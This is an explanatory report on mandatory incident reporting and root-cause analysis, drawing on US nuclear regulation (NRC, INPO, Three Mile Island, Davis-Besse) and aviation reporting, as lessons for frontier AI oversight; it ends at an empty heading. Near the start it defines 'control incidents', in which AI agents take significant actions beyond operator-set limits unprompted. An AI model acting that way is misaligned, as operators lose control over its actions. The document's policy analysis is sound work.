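# Mandatory incident reports with stated causes and shared lessons, and their use for frontier AI

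## What an incident report with a root-cause statement is

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, which an organisation sends to an outside body. Laws in many countries require some of these reports in nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and banking. The more demanding laws also require the organisation to explain why the failure happened and what it will change, and some authorities then circulate the findings so that other operators can avoid the same failure. A report to an authority about a single failure or close call is called an event report, and the part that explains why it happened is the root-cause statement.

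A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. What these companies should report is now a practical question because California, New York and the European Union have written incident reporting into law (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), and because developers disclosed a series of control incidents in 2026. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach limits its operator has set.

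### From the event to the lesson

Suppose a cooling pump at a chemical plant fails and the plant shuts down for a day. The pump failed because a seal had worn through. Nobody had replaced the seal because it wasn't due for replacement until it was three years old, under a maintenance schedule that someone had copied from a different pump model with longer-lasting seals.

*Increasing the Learning Potential from Events* (Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues, 2013) describes learning from incidents as a series of processes that starts with reporting and ends with verifying the effect. Learning can fail at any step, and what is lost depends on which step fails.

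An incident report starts with an event that somebody has to notice. Software failures are easier to miss than a dead pump. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. If an operator hears the seal squealing and stops the pump in time, the event is a near miss, meaning that it caused no harm but easily could have. Near misses make up most of the available evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. An authority that receives no reports of such events can learn only from the ones that cause damage.

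The trigger is the legal test that decides whether an organisation must report an event. Without one, each company decides for itself what to report, and underreporting (the gap between the events that meet the test and those that organisations report) cannot be defined. A badly drawn trigger is nearly as bad. Some US state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to research that Wei and Heim summarise, states that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. A trigger can also be too broad, so that the authority receives more trivial reports than it can handle.

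The organisation next sends a short initial notification, before it knows the cause. For the pump, it might report only that this model failed for an unknown reason. Without that notice, other owners of the same pump would keep using it for the months investigators need to find the cause. The European Commission's template for AI incidents follows the same logic. Sidhu and colleagues note that organisations using it give the likely cause early and the definitive root causes in the final report.

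Investigators need to gather evidence early, before someone throws away the old seal and the night shift forgets what it heard. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a technical standard for the department's own sites and contractors, advises analysts to start charting the sequence of events immediately after discovery, even if there are gaps, and to fill them in as they go. For an AI agent, the evidence includes the log of what the agent did and the record of who changed its permissions and when. Without these, investigators would be guessing.

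The root-cause statement makes the report useful to engineers at other plants, because they can check where their own schedule came from instead of learning only that a pump broke. A corrective action is a change made so that the same cause does not produce another event. Here, the corrective actions are a new schedule for this pump model and a search for other copied schedules. Organisations often write such actions down and then fail to carry them out. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) gives estimates ranging from 45% to 70% for the share that hospitals implement.

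Someone also has to check that the corrective action worked and kept working. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) corrects a popular classroom story about the Lincoln Memorial. Midges dazzled by the floodlights were splattering the memorial, and the cleaning was wearing away the stone. An entomologist suggested switching the lights on an hour later, and the number of midges fell by about 85%. An early check would have recorded a success, but tourists who had come a long way to photograph the memorial complained every day, and the change was reversed.

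The last step is lessons feedback, in which the authority sends its findings to every organisation that could suffer the same failure. The Department of Energy makes its sites report causes in a common set of codes so that a site with a similar weakness can find the matching report. Without feedback, the authority collects reports, but each plant has to discover the same weakness for itself. Researchers have paid too little attention to these later steps. The literature most often describes incident analysis, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency.

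### Immediate, contributing and root causes

The immediate cause of the shutdown, which the U.S. Department of Energy calls the direct cause, is the seal's failure. A contributing cause is a condition that made the event more likely or worse but did not by itself produce it. If the seal had dripped for a week and the night shift had nowhere to log the drip, the lack of a log would be a contributing cause. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the event and would prevent others like it. The Department adds that root causes concern whole classes of deficiency, while a lesser cause concerns a single fault. The copied schedule is a root cause because correcting it would mean that every pump of this model gets its new seal in time.

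But other causes fit too, and each makes someone different responsible for the fix. If the stated cause is the worn seal, a technician replaces it and the matter is closed. If it is the copied schedule, the maintenance planner has to rewrite it. If it is the lack of a rule for reviewing schedules when the plant buys new equipment, management has to write one. The stated cause could also be that the manufacturer sold two similar models with a single manual. The plant, which writes the report, would then have little left to fix, and every other customer would have an urgent reason to read the report.

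### Three ways to look for causes

The simplest way to find a root cause is to ask "why" repeatedly, as in the pump story above. Taiichi Ohno made this practice central to Toyota's production system, holding that asking why five times makes clear both the nature of a problem and its solution. The method takes minutes and needs no training. The Department of Energy accepts it for quick analyses of lesser problems but says it is "not a preferred method" for finding root causes.

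A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through every fault that had to occur first, joining them with AND and OR. If the plant has a standby pump, the tree for the shutdown is (seal fails OR motor fails) AND standby pump fails to start. Unlike the series of whys about the seal, the tree shows that a standby pump that starts on demand would have kept the plant running whichever part of the main pump had broken.

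Barrier analysis identifies the protections that stood between the hazard and the harm, and why each one failed. The Department of Energy gives the example of a pipefitter whose jackhammer struck a 13,200-volt cable indoors. The crew was using preliminary drawings, which did not show the cable. Neither the pipefitters nor their planner knew that digging indoors required a permit, so nobody applied for one, and the review that comes with a permit never happened. No rule required protective equipment for jackhammering, and the pipefitter wore none that would stop a shock. Any one of these barriers might have prevented the injury or made it less severe if it had worked.

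### Where the analysis stops

The main objection to root-cause statements is that nothing in an accident itself identifies one cause as the root. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the cause of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop looking.

Card shows how much that rule can affect an investigation, using the example of a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient. One sound chain of whys leads from a missing wristband to a broken printer to the printer's poor design. Another equally sound chain runs through two patients with similar names in one room, a shortage of nurses and an outbreak of norovirus, and ends at a ward culture of "just get the job done". The first chain would lead a team to buy a new printer, and the second to try to change the culture. A full tree diagram of the same error contains more than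 75 causes and contributing factors, and a single chain of whys picks out less than 3% of them as targets for action. Card also denies that the deepest cause is the best place to act. A bar-code reader that blocks the drug until someone has scanned the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer, even though it acts very close to the accident.

Where investigators stop looking for causes often depends on what can be fixed. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), an interview study of 22 Swedish accident investigators, found that many investigations end at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy already available. Peerally and colleagues describe a less innocent version, in which the team settles on a mutually convenient cause and leaves out whatever the organisation considers beyond its control.

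Leveson (2026), who invented a competing method, goes further in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* and argues that fault trees and other tools of that generation rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete, now that computers run so much of the machinery. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on developments in accident investigation methods* (2008) takes an intermediate position. It concludes that nuclear power is complex enough to need the newer methods, but that most of the incidents the industry actually investigates are simple enough for less elaborate ones. Failures of AI agents may be complex more often than pump failures are. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework in which investigators look for causes of these failures in the system (such as its training data), in its context (such as the tools it had access to) and in errors of interpretation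 (such as misreading a request). A single incident can easily involve all three.

The best reply to the objection is that a report can name more than one cause. Card wants investigators to identify all the key hazards behind an incident and then either address or deliberately accept each one. The Department of Energy's charts have room for several causes, and analysts draw a dashed outline around any event or condition that they assume but cannot yet support with evidence. The list of cause codes includes one for incidents where a proper analysis found no cause, which a form with a single compulsory box would rule out. A good report on the pump would list the seal, the unlogged drip, the copied schedule and the missing review rule, with the supporting record attached to each.

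Investigators still have to stop somewhere, even when they list more causes. But a longer list lets an outsider see where they stopped and ask what lies behind the last cause. That seems enough to justify keeping the root-cause statement, provided that such an outsider exists and is entitled to ask.

### What a lawmaker has to decide

Incident reports can be used to warn others, to learn from what happened, and to hold someone to account, and each use has different requirements. To warn other plants, an authority needs a report within hours or days, but it can accept a wrong guess about the cause. Learning takes longer and depends on candour, so it usually requires reporting protection (a rule that limits punishment or liability for what a reporter discloses in good faith) and often de-identification (the removal of details that would reveal which organisation or person a report concerns).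 Holding someone to account requires the details that de-identification removes.

Wei and Heim find that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, since few people volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. Accountability is still useful. In one study they cite, compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because it deterred careless practice. But too much emphasis on accountability can reduce learning, because firms that expect a report to surface in court may deliberately keep fewer records.

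From a review of nine US industries, Wei and Heim derive seven dimensions on which a reporting system can vary.

| Dimension | Options | What hangs on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Whether reporters have reason to fear the reader |
| Who reports, who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Whose knowledge reaches the authority, and whether it can punish |
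| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Whether wide sharing could help an attacker |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | How early the trigger applies |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | How much depends on goodwill |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open; confidential; anonymous | Who can trace a report to its source |
| Action after the report | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Who learns of the report, and what the reporter faces |

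The pump example illustrates the fourth row. A wrong schedule in a file is a hazard, and it becomes a situation once the plant runs a pump on that schedule. If an operator stops the pump just in time, that is a near miss, while the day's shutdown is a harm event. Compulsory systems mostly cover severe harm events, and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, so a lawmaker who wants both kinds of information may well need two sets of rules.

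None of the seven dimensions determines whether a report must state a cause. Wei and Heim address only the design of institutions and set aside working details such as documentation. A legislature that wants root causes must therefore also decide when the cause is due, how many causes the form allows, what evidence the reporter must attach, and who checks a year later whether the new schedule is in use. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus even on whether an AI incident report should contain enough information for someone to work out the cause, or only enough to show that the incident deserves investigation.

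## Nuclear power in the United States: event reports and the operators' own institute

American nuclear plants already sent failure reports to their regulator in the 1970s. The reports did little to help other plants, because nobody had the job of turning one plant's failure into instructions for the rest.

### A warning that never reached the control room

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost part of its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor to make steam. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but stuck open, letting coolant escape. But the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, appeared to be rising, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were supplying more. They took about twenty minutes to work out what was wrong and close a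 backup valve on the same line. The reactor had been running at only about 9% power, and the fuel was not damaged.

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered the core. He proposed new instructions on when operators could safely cut the emergency cooling, but the proposal stalled inside the company and no plant received the instructions. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where another of the company's reactors was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the situation in the same way and throttled the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

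The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described this history in its October 1979 report. The history is an unusually clear case of a failure to pass on lessons, because the Davis-Besse operators had noticed the event, the engineers had found the right cause, and one of the engineers had proposed the right fix.

### What a plant must report, and how fast

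The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, rewrote its reporting rules in 1983, partly in response to Three Mile Island, according to its *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*. Until then, each plant had to report what its own technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, required. The 1983 final rule, *Licensee Event Report System*, applied a single set of requirements to every operating commercial plant from 1 January 1984.

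Two sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) now do most of the work. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, governs the initial notification, which is usually a telephone call to the NRC's operations centre. The second, 10 CFR 50.73, governs the written event report, which the industry calls a Licensee Event Report. The main triggers are these:

| Deadline | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or deliberately departs from its operating limits to protect the public |
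| 4 hours | The plant starts a shutdown that its limits require; a running reactor trips unexpectedly; emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; the plant plans a news release on a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; the plant is in a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly degrades safety; certain safety systems start unexpectedly; something could have prevented a safety function; the plant loses major emergency communications |
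| 60 days, in writing | Many of the events above; operation outside the plant's limits; one cause disables two independent sets of safety equipment; a radioactive release exceeds 20 times the set concentration limits; a fire or natural event actually threatens the plant's safety |

After the call, the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the plant to tell the NRC immediately about any worsening of conditions and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood" while the event lasts. A plant that discovers a past event must report it if it happened within the previous three years.

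Several of these triggers cover near misses. One requires a plant to report anything that *could have* prevented a safety function, even if nobody needed that function at the time. But the plant need not report the failure of a single component under this trigger if working backup equipment in the same system could have done the job. If the pump with the worn seal had been part of a reactor's safety cooling, this trigger would not have applied as long as the standby pump worked, but it would have applied if the copied maintenance schedule had ruined the seals in both pumps. This distinction seems sensible, since a cause that also disables the backup is much more dangerous than an ordinary breakdown.

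The NRC negotiated some of this wording with the companies that have to file the reports. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) lengthened the reporting deadlines, including the one for written reports from 30 days to 60, and dropped the requirement to report events of little safety significance. Twenty-four plant owners, two utility organisations and one state agency commented. The NRC had wanted reports of any significantly degraded component whose problem might also affect similar components in the plant. Most commenters objected strongly, partly because they would have had to screen every component failure. The agency instead adopted a narrower test, which covers a single cause that could have prevented a safety function in two or more sets of equipment in different systems.

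Most commenters wanted plants to report the activation only of systems that their own safety documents classed as "engineered safety features". The NRC insisted on a fixed list because those documents were inconsistent. Most plants classed the ventilation of the fuel building as a safety feature, but several did not class their emergency diesel generators as one, so a rule based on the plants' own labels would have missed equipment that matters a great deal to risk.

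In a September 2024 supplement to its reporting guidelines, the NRC clarified when the time limit for reporting degraded and unanalysed conditions starts. If a plant cannot readily tell whether such a condition exists, the time limit starts at "discovery", when the plant completes the evaluation that confirms the condition. In the guidance's example, tests on a reactor's fuel showed four confirmed leaks and twelve possible ones. Further work showed that the twelve suspicious readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel, and the plant had nothing to report under this trigger.

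The change should reduce the number of notifications that plants later withdraw. It also gives the plant some control over its own deadline. The main limit on that control in the guidance is that the evaluation should be proportionate to the possible safety significance.

### The cause, "if known"

The written report has to make sense to a reader who knows reactors but not this plant. It must cover the state of the plant beforehand, when things happened, how staff discovered each failure, and the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed. The model number lets engineers at other plants check for the same part.

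The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a plant to report the "cause of each component or system failure or personnel error, if known". The plant must also describe "any corrective actions planned as a result of the event", including actions that make similar events less likely, and refer to "any previous similar events at the same plant that are known to the licensee" (the company that holds the operating licence).

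A plant can file a valid report without stating a cause, which is a weaker requirement than the industry's reputation for root-cause analysis might suggest. The term "root cause" appears only in the requirement to discuss the circumstances of each root cause that involves human performance. The clause on earlier events covers only those at the same plant. If today's wording had applied in 1979, a report on Three Mile Island would not have had to mention the earlier event at Davis-Besse.

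The quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to the same part of the code, impose a firmer duty to find causes. For a significant condition adverse to quality, the plant must determine the cause, with no "if known" exception, and take corrective action to prevent a repetition. A plant may therefore send its report before it understands the event, but it must keep investigating, and the NRC can demand a supplement when an event is unusually complex or significant. If the report had to give a definite cause by day 60, plants would probably present more guesses as fact.

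### One event from leak to repair

One case in the NRC's 2024 guidance, from a plant it does not name, shows what such a report can convey. During a hot shutdown, staff found leaks at six of the flanges that join the control rod drives to nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. One flange was eroded and pitted. When workers removed the nut ring beneath it, they found that about half of one section had corroded away and that two of its four bolt holes no longer gripped the bolt threads.

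An inspection traced the leaks to gaskets that had deteriorated with age. The plant replaced one drive and fitted all six with graphite gaskets of a new design. The plant had to report the event because the defect in the reactor's cooling system was worse than the engineering code allows.

An engineer at another plant could act on this by checking the age and type of the gaskets there. In another case in the same guidance, inspectors found pinhole damage in roughly 300 fuel rods, spread over 136 of the reactor's 157 fuel assemblies. Debris had lodged at the bottom of the assemblies and rubbed through the metal. The investigation traced the debris to machining work during the previous refuelling outage, which gives other plants a reason to look at how they clean up after repairs.

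Other reports are much less informative. The abstract of one describes how operators shut the reactor down by hand after a feedwater pump failed. The stated cause is a failure of the pump's motor, and the main corrective action is replacing the motor. This describes the event adequately but gives other plants almost nothing to look for.

### Who checks the reports

The NRC's resident inspectors have their own offices at the plants. Under the agency's *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), inspectors review every written event report, usually within a year of receiving it. They check whether the report is accurate and complete and whether the corrective actions are appropriate. They can compare it with plant logs, computer data and interviews with the staff involved, and sometimes with what an inspector saw in the control room. They also follow up on events that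 a plant may have failed to report and can examine why a plant withdrew a notification.

The NRC can send inspectors after the initial notification, well before the cause is known. For events that meet the agency's criteria, analysts may produce a first estimate of the risk within four to eight hours of getting the relevant information. The NRC then decides whether to send a special inspection team, a larger augmented inspection team or a full incident investigation team.

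A separate inspection procedure covers each plant's corrective-action programme, the internal system staff use to record problems and track repairs. Most of these problems don't meet the criteria for a mandatory report. Inspectors who sample the programme can check whether the plant made the changes it promised, which is the stage where many hospital investigations fail. They can also spot a fault that recurs under different descriptions.

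Another rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information a plant gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. A misleading report is therefore a violation in its own right.

The NRC also analyses for itself how close an event came to disaster. According to its history of the programme, the Lewis Report, a 1978 review of reactor risk, urged analysts to study "potentially significant sequences and precursors" with the methods of a full risk assessment. The analyst takes what failed as given and calculates the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. Suppose an event disables the main cooling and leaves two independent backups, one with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed and the other a 1 in 50 chance. The conditional probability of core damage is then 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000.

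The NRC treats an event as a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The calculation's accuracy depends on the model of the plant, and real backups are rarely so independent. But it lets the agency rank near misses without relying on the operator's judgment of how serious they were.

### How the lessons travel

The NRC sends lessons to plants in several forms. An information notice describes a problem and requires no reply, while a bulletin usually requires a written response. Most event reports are public, so analysts have been able to sort more than a decade of them for what was relevant to Britain's assessment of a new boiling-water reactor. In *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, the NRC also posts certain reports that reveal manufacturing defects.

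In December 1979 the utilities created a second channel by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its staff screen events from across the industry, including details that members share in confidence, and send members an analysis, with recommendations, of those that matter to other plants. Nobody had done this for the Davis-Besse event in 1977.

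Roughly every two years, INPO also sends a team that includes experienced staff from other plants to spend a couple of weeks at a site, watching people work and reviewing how the plant has responded to earlier recommendations. The team reports its findings to the company's management, and INPO gives the plant a grade, which it does not publish. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people they know.

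Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that the utilities own, has made INPO membership a condition of cover and has taken INPO's grades into account when setting premiums, so a poor grade can be expensive. This gives INPO some leverage over its members even though it has no legal power to fine or close a plant.

INPO's equipment-failure data are also proprietary. The NRC has shared a reliability database built on them only with its own staff and INPO member plants, a closed arrangement somewhat like the airlines' pooled data. Because of this secrecy, people who live near a reactor cannot see its INPO grade, and outside researchers cannot easily test whether the grades predict anything.

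### The Critical Mass ruling

INPO voluntarily gave the NRC copies of its event analyses, on the understanding that the agency would not release them without permission. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the dispute went to court.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency, holding that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Information that the government compelled had to meet a stricter test to be kept confidential. The judges reasoned that a company can stop volunteering information but must keep filing required reports.

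Critical Mass had objected that agencies and industries could now agree to keep reports voluntary in order to hide them. The court replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. The court may have read the statute correctly, but the objection still matters when designing a new regime. If the most informative analyses are always voluntary, the public sees only the less informative ones. The nuclear regime is tolerable in this respect because it requires a public report alongside the confidential one.

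### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, explains why companies would criticise one another's plants and pay to do so. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry, because the public and politicians would not distinguish the good operators from the bad one. Each company's survival therefore depended on its weakest peer, which gave the strong companies a reason to share what they knew and to put pressure on the weak ones.

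Rees did not claim that peer pressure was enough. One of his main cases is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC ordered to shut down in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years, with little effect. The company listened much more carefully after the shutdown. INPO took its criticism to the top of the company, other utility executives joined in, and the senior leadership changed.

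The argument also rests on conditions that other industries may lack. In the 1980s most utilities were regional monopolies, so a company that helped a distant plant run better lost no customers to it. The utilities used similar technology and faced the same regulator, and their executives had just seen an accident at one company damage the rest. AI developers are commercial rivals, which gives them a reason not to help each other even if they fear that an accident at one company would hurt them all.

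### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

The regime's most embarrassing failure was at Davis-Besse, the plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. The coolant in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel when it leaks. The NRC had warned plants about this in 1988. By the late 1990s, boric acid deposits were building up on top of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel. Staff attributed them to leaking flanges on the control rod drives, much like the ones in the NRC's anonymous example. That explanation was plausible and partly true, which made it easier to leave the deposits in place.

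Sharing lessons between plants then partly worked. In 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the vessel head. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to similar plants, requiring each one to describe its past inspections and future plans. In its answers, FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, misrepresented how well its staff had been able to inspect the head. NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection, but after negotiations the agency let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had influenced the decision.

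In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity beside it. Acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only the thin stainless-steel lining, which had not burst, to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's precursor analysts later estimated the added probability of core damage from the plant's combined problems at about 6 in 1,000, well into the range for a significant precursor.

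The NRC did not fine FirstEnergy until 2005, when it imposed a $5.45 million penalty. In January 2006 the company accepted a $28 million settlement with the Justice Department and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. The fines were small compared with the cost of the repairs and the two-year shutdown, so avoiding a long outage was probably a stronger incentive than avoiding a penalty.

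Davis-Besse had almost every check described above, including resident inspectors, a corrective-action programme, INPO evaluations and a legal duty of accuracy. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the company and the wider industry had all failed to assess and follow up relevant operating experience. Staff had recorded the deposits and had been changing clogged air-monitor filters unusually often, but nobody connected these facts and insisted on cleaning the head to look at the metal. The episode is a strong argument for letting inspectors examine the physical evidence behind a company's answer, though it also shows that inspectors may not use that right when they have it.

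### Fewer events, and possibly fewer notifications

The average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year in the early 1980s, but less than once a year by the 2000s. Event reports may well explain some of the improvement, since plants fixed many faults after reading about similar ones at other plants. But they can't explain all of it, because over the same period the industry also improved operator training and replaced equipment, some of the worse plants closed, and utilities had strong financial reasons to avoid outages. There was no comparison group of reactors without event reports, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

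The number of reports is an even poorer measure. In 2000 the NRC expected its new list of safety systems to reduce the number of events that plants reported under that trigger, so part of any later fall is due to the rule change rather than safer reactors. Accident precursors and automatic trips are better indicators, but they also don't show which change produced the improvement.

The NRC may soon loosen its reporting rules. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked the NRC to abolish all immediate notifications for events short of an emergency. The NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024) would abolish six of them, including those for an unexpected start of certain safety systems and for conditions that could have prevented a safety function. It would keep the 60-day written reports. The NRC staff estimated the net benefit at about $3.7 million over the lifetime of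 the rule, at a 7% discount rate, which is small for a whole industry.

The NRC currently posts these notifications on its website by the next business day. The staff acknowledged that under the proposal, headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. One staff member formally objected, arguing that the proposal went against the agency's commitment to openness and would shift work to the resident inspectors, and that the staff had not shown the agency could stay informed without relying on those inspectors. The majority replied that ordinary inspections and the written reports would keep the NRC sufficiently informed.

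As of July 2026, the NRC had last amended 50.73 in 2007 and 50.72 in 2023. The parallel requirements for reactors licensed under Part 53, which the NRC published in March 2026, also require a cause only "if known", according to the eCFR. But an executive order of May 2025 required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. By February 2026 the agency had merged the notification proposal into a larger package on licensing, decommissioning and oversight, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

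That package has run late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, listed 14 September as the expected date for the proposed rule and 31 March 2027 for the final one. On 11 September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight for existing plants and new applicants.

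The agency has since reduced the inspections on which the 2024 argument relied. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, puts the reduction in safety inspection resources at about 38%. The firm rightly points out that the current fleet performs well and that INPO contributes to this performance independently of the NRC. But the staff's case for dropping the six notifications assumed that inspectors would find out for themselves what they had previously learned from the telephone calls, and the NRC should redo that analysis with the reduced inspection hours.

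## Airlines: reports protected from blame and data pooled between rivals

Four years before Three Mile Island, the airlines had a failure much like the one that followed Davis-Besse. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet descending towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly on the approach. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

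A pilot who reports such a mistake may give the regulator evidence of a violation, and an airline that shares the report may reveal the mistake to competitors and journalists. Aviation's reporting rules are largely meant to address these two fears.

### Reports that go to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and airlines, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Few people wanted to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone, began receiving the reports instead in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms and invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anybody else to report hazards to NASA as a third party.

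According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports are active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics. They remove names, send out alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the reports into a database that anyone can search. The promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's identity.

People who report incidents also get a limited waiver of penalties. For example, if a pilot accidentally climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude and a controller notices, the FAA will not suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not apply if the event involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found the pilot in violation within the past five years (NASA, 2021). The FAA can still record the new violation, according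 to the law firm Shackelford, which can rule out another waiver for the next five years.

The original immunity was broader. When the FAA moved to narrow it in 1979, critics told Congress that safety would suffer, but people kept filing reports. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, has put the total at more than 1.5 million, and the total has grown since. So a limited waiver seems to be enough to keep reports coming. The waiver probably also affects which events people report, because a pilot gains most from filing when a controller has already seen the mistake.

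### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, makes reporting a legal duty. Unlike the American nuclear rules, it places that duty first on individuals. Pilots in command, aircraft designers and mechanics, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff and the people who fuel, load and de-ice aircraft must all report. They normally report through their employer's system, but a manager would find it harder to conceal an event because each individual has their own duty to report it.

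Events that may pose a significant risk to safety must be reported even if they did no harm, which includes many near misses. The listed events fall into four groups: flight operations (such as a fuel problem or an incapacitated pilot), technical faults and maintenance, air traffic control, and airports and ground services. The detailed list is in a companion law, Implementing Regulation 2015/1018, which SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* describes as the second of the two main European texts.

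| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after learning of the event | The individual | Report it, usually to the employer |
| 72 hours after the employer learns of it | The employer | Pass the details to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency |
| 30 days after the individual's report | An employer that has identified a risk | Send any preliminary analysis and the planned action |
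| Three months after the individual's report, "in principle" | The same employer | Send the final analysis, where required |
| 30 days after entry in the national database | The national authority | Copy the report to the European Central Repository |

The employer must carry out its corrective actions promptly and monitor whether they work. If the authority considers them inadequate, it must make sure the employer does more. But the 30-day and three-month deadlines apply only if the employer's own analysis has identified an actual or potential risk. Otherwise, the employer need not send a follow-up unless the authority asks for one.

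The regulation does not strictly require employers to state a root cause either. They must identify "safety hazards", which is a looser test. The compulsory data fields include a narrative, the type of event and a risk classification, but no cause. The quality of the explanation therefore depends heavily on the employer's own analysis, as it does under the NRC's rule, which requires a cause only "if known".

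National authorities and accident investigators across the EU have full online access to the central repository, but airlines have to request information from it. The authority will normally supply information in full only if it concerns the airline's own equipment, operations or field of activity. Anything else is aggregated or anonymised, unless the airline gives a detailed written justification. The public gets a yearly national review of aggregated data. This system is much less open than the American nuclear one. An airline cannot ask about a hazard it has never heard of, so it depends on its regulator to notice the pattern and pass it on. Authorities must also alert one another to problems that may require action elsewhere.

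### Where protection from blame ends

The European rules rest on what the industry calls a just culture, in which people are not punished for honest mistakes but can be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The national database contains no names. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and the state must not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation that it knows about only because someone reported it.

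These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" is combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A mechanic would probably keep the protection after misreading a label and fitting the wrong seal, but probably not after signing for a seal that nobody fitted.

National criminal law can override the ban on proceedings, and victims can still sue. After a crash, a prosecutor may also decide in hindsight that a risk was obvious. So someone whose conduct was near the limit of what the rules protect cannot be sure of being covered when deciding whether to report. EU member states may extend the protection to civil and criminal cases, but they do not have to.

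The rules still let authorities take any action that safety requires. A regulator can ground an aircraft because of what a pilot reported, even though it is not allowed to punish the pilot for it. Separating correction from punishment seems to be the most useful part of the design, since a regulator that could neither correct nor punish would have little use for the reports.

### Investigators who cannot punish

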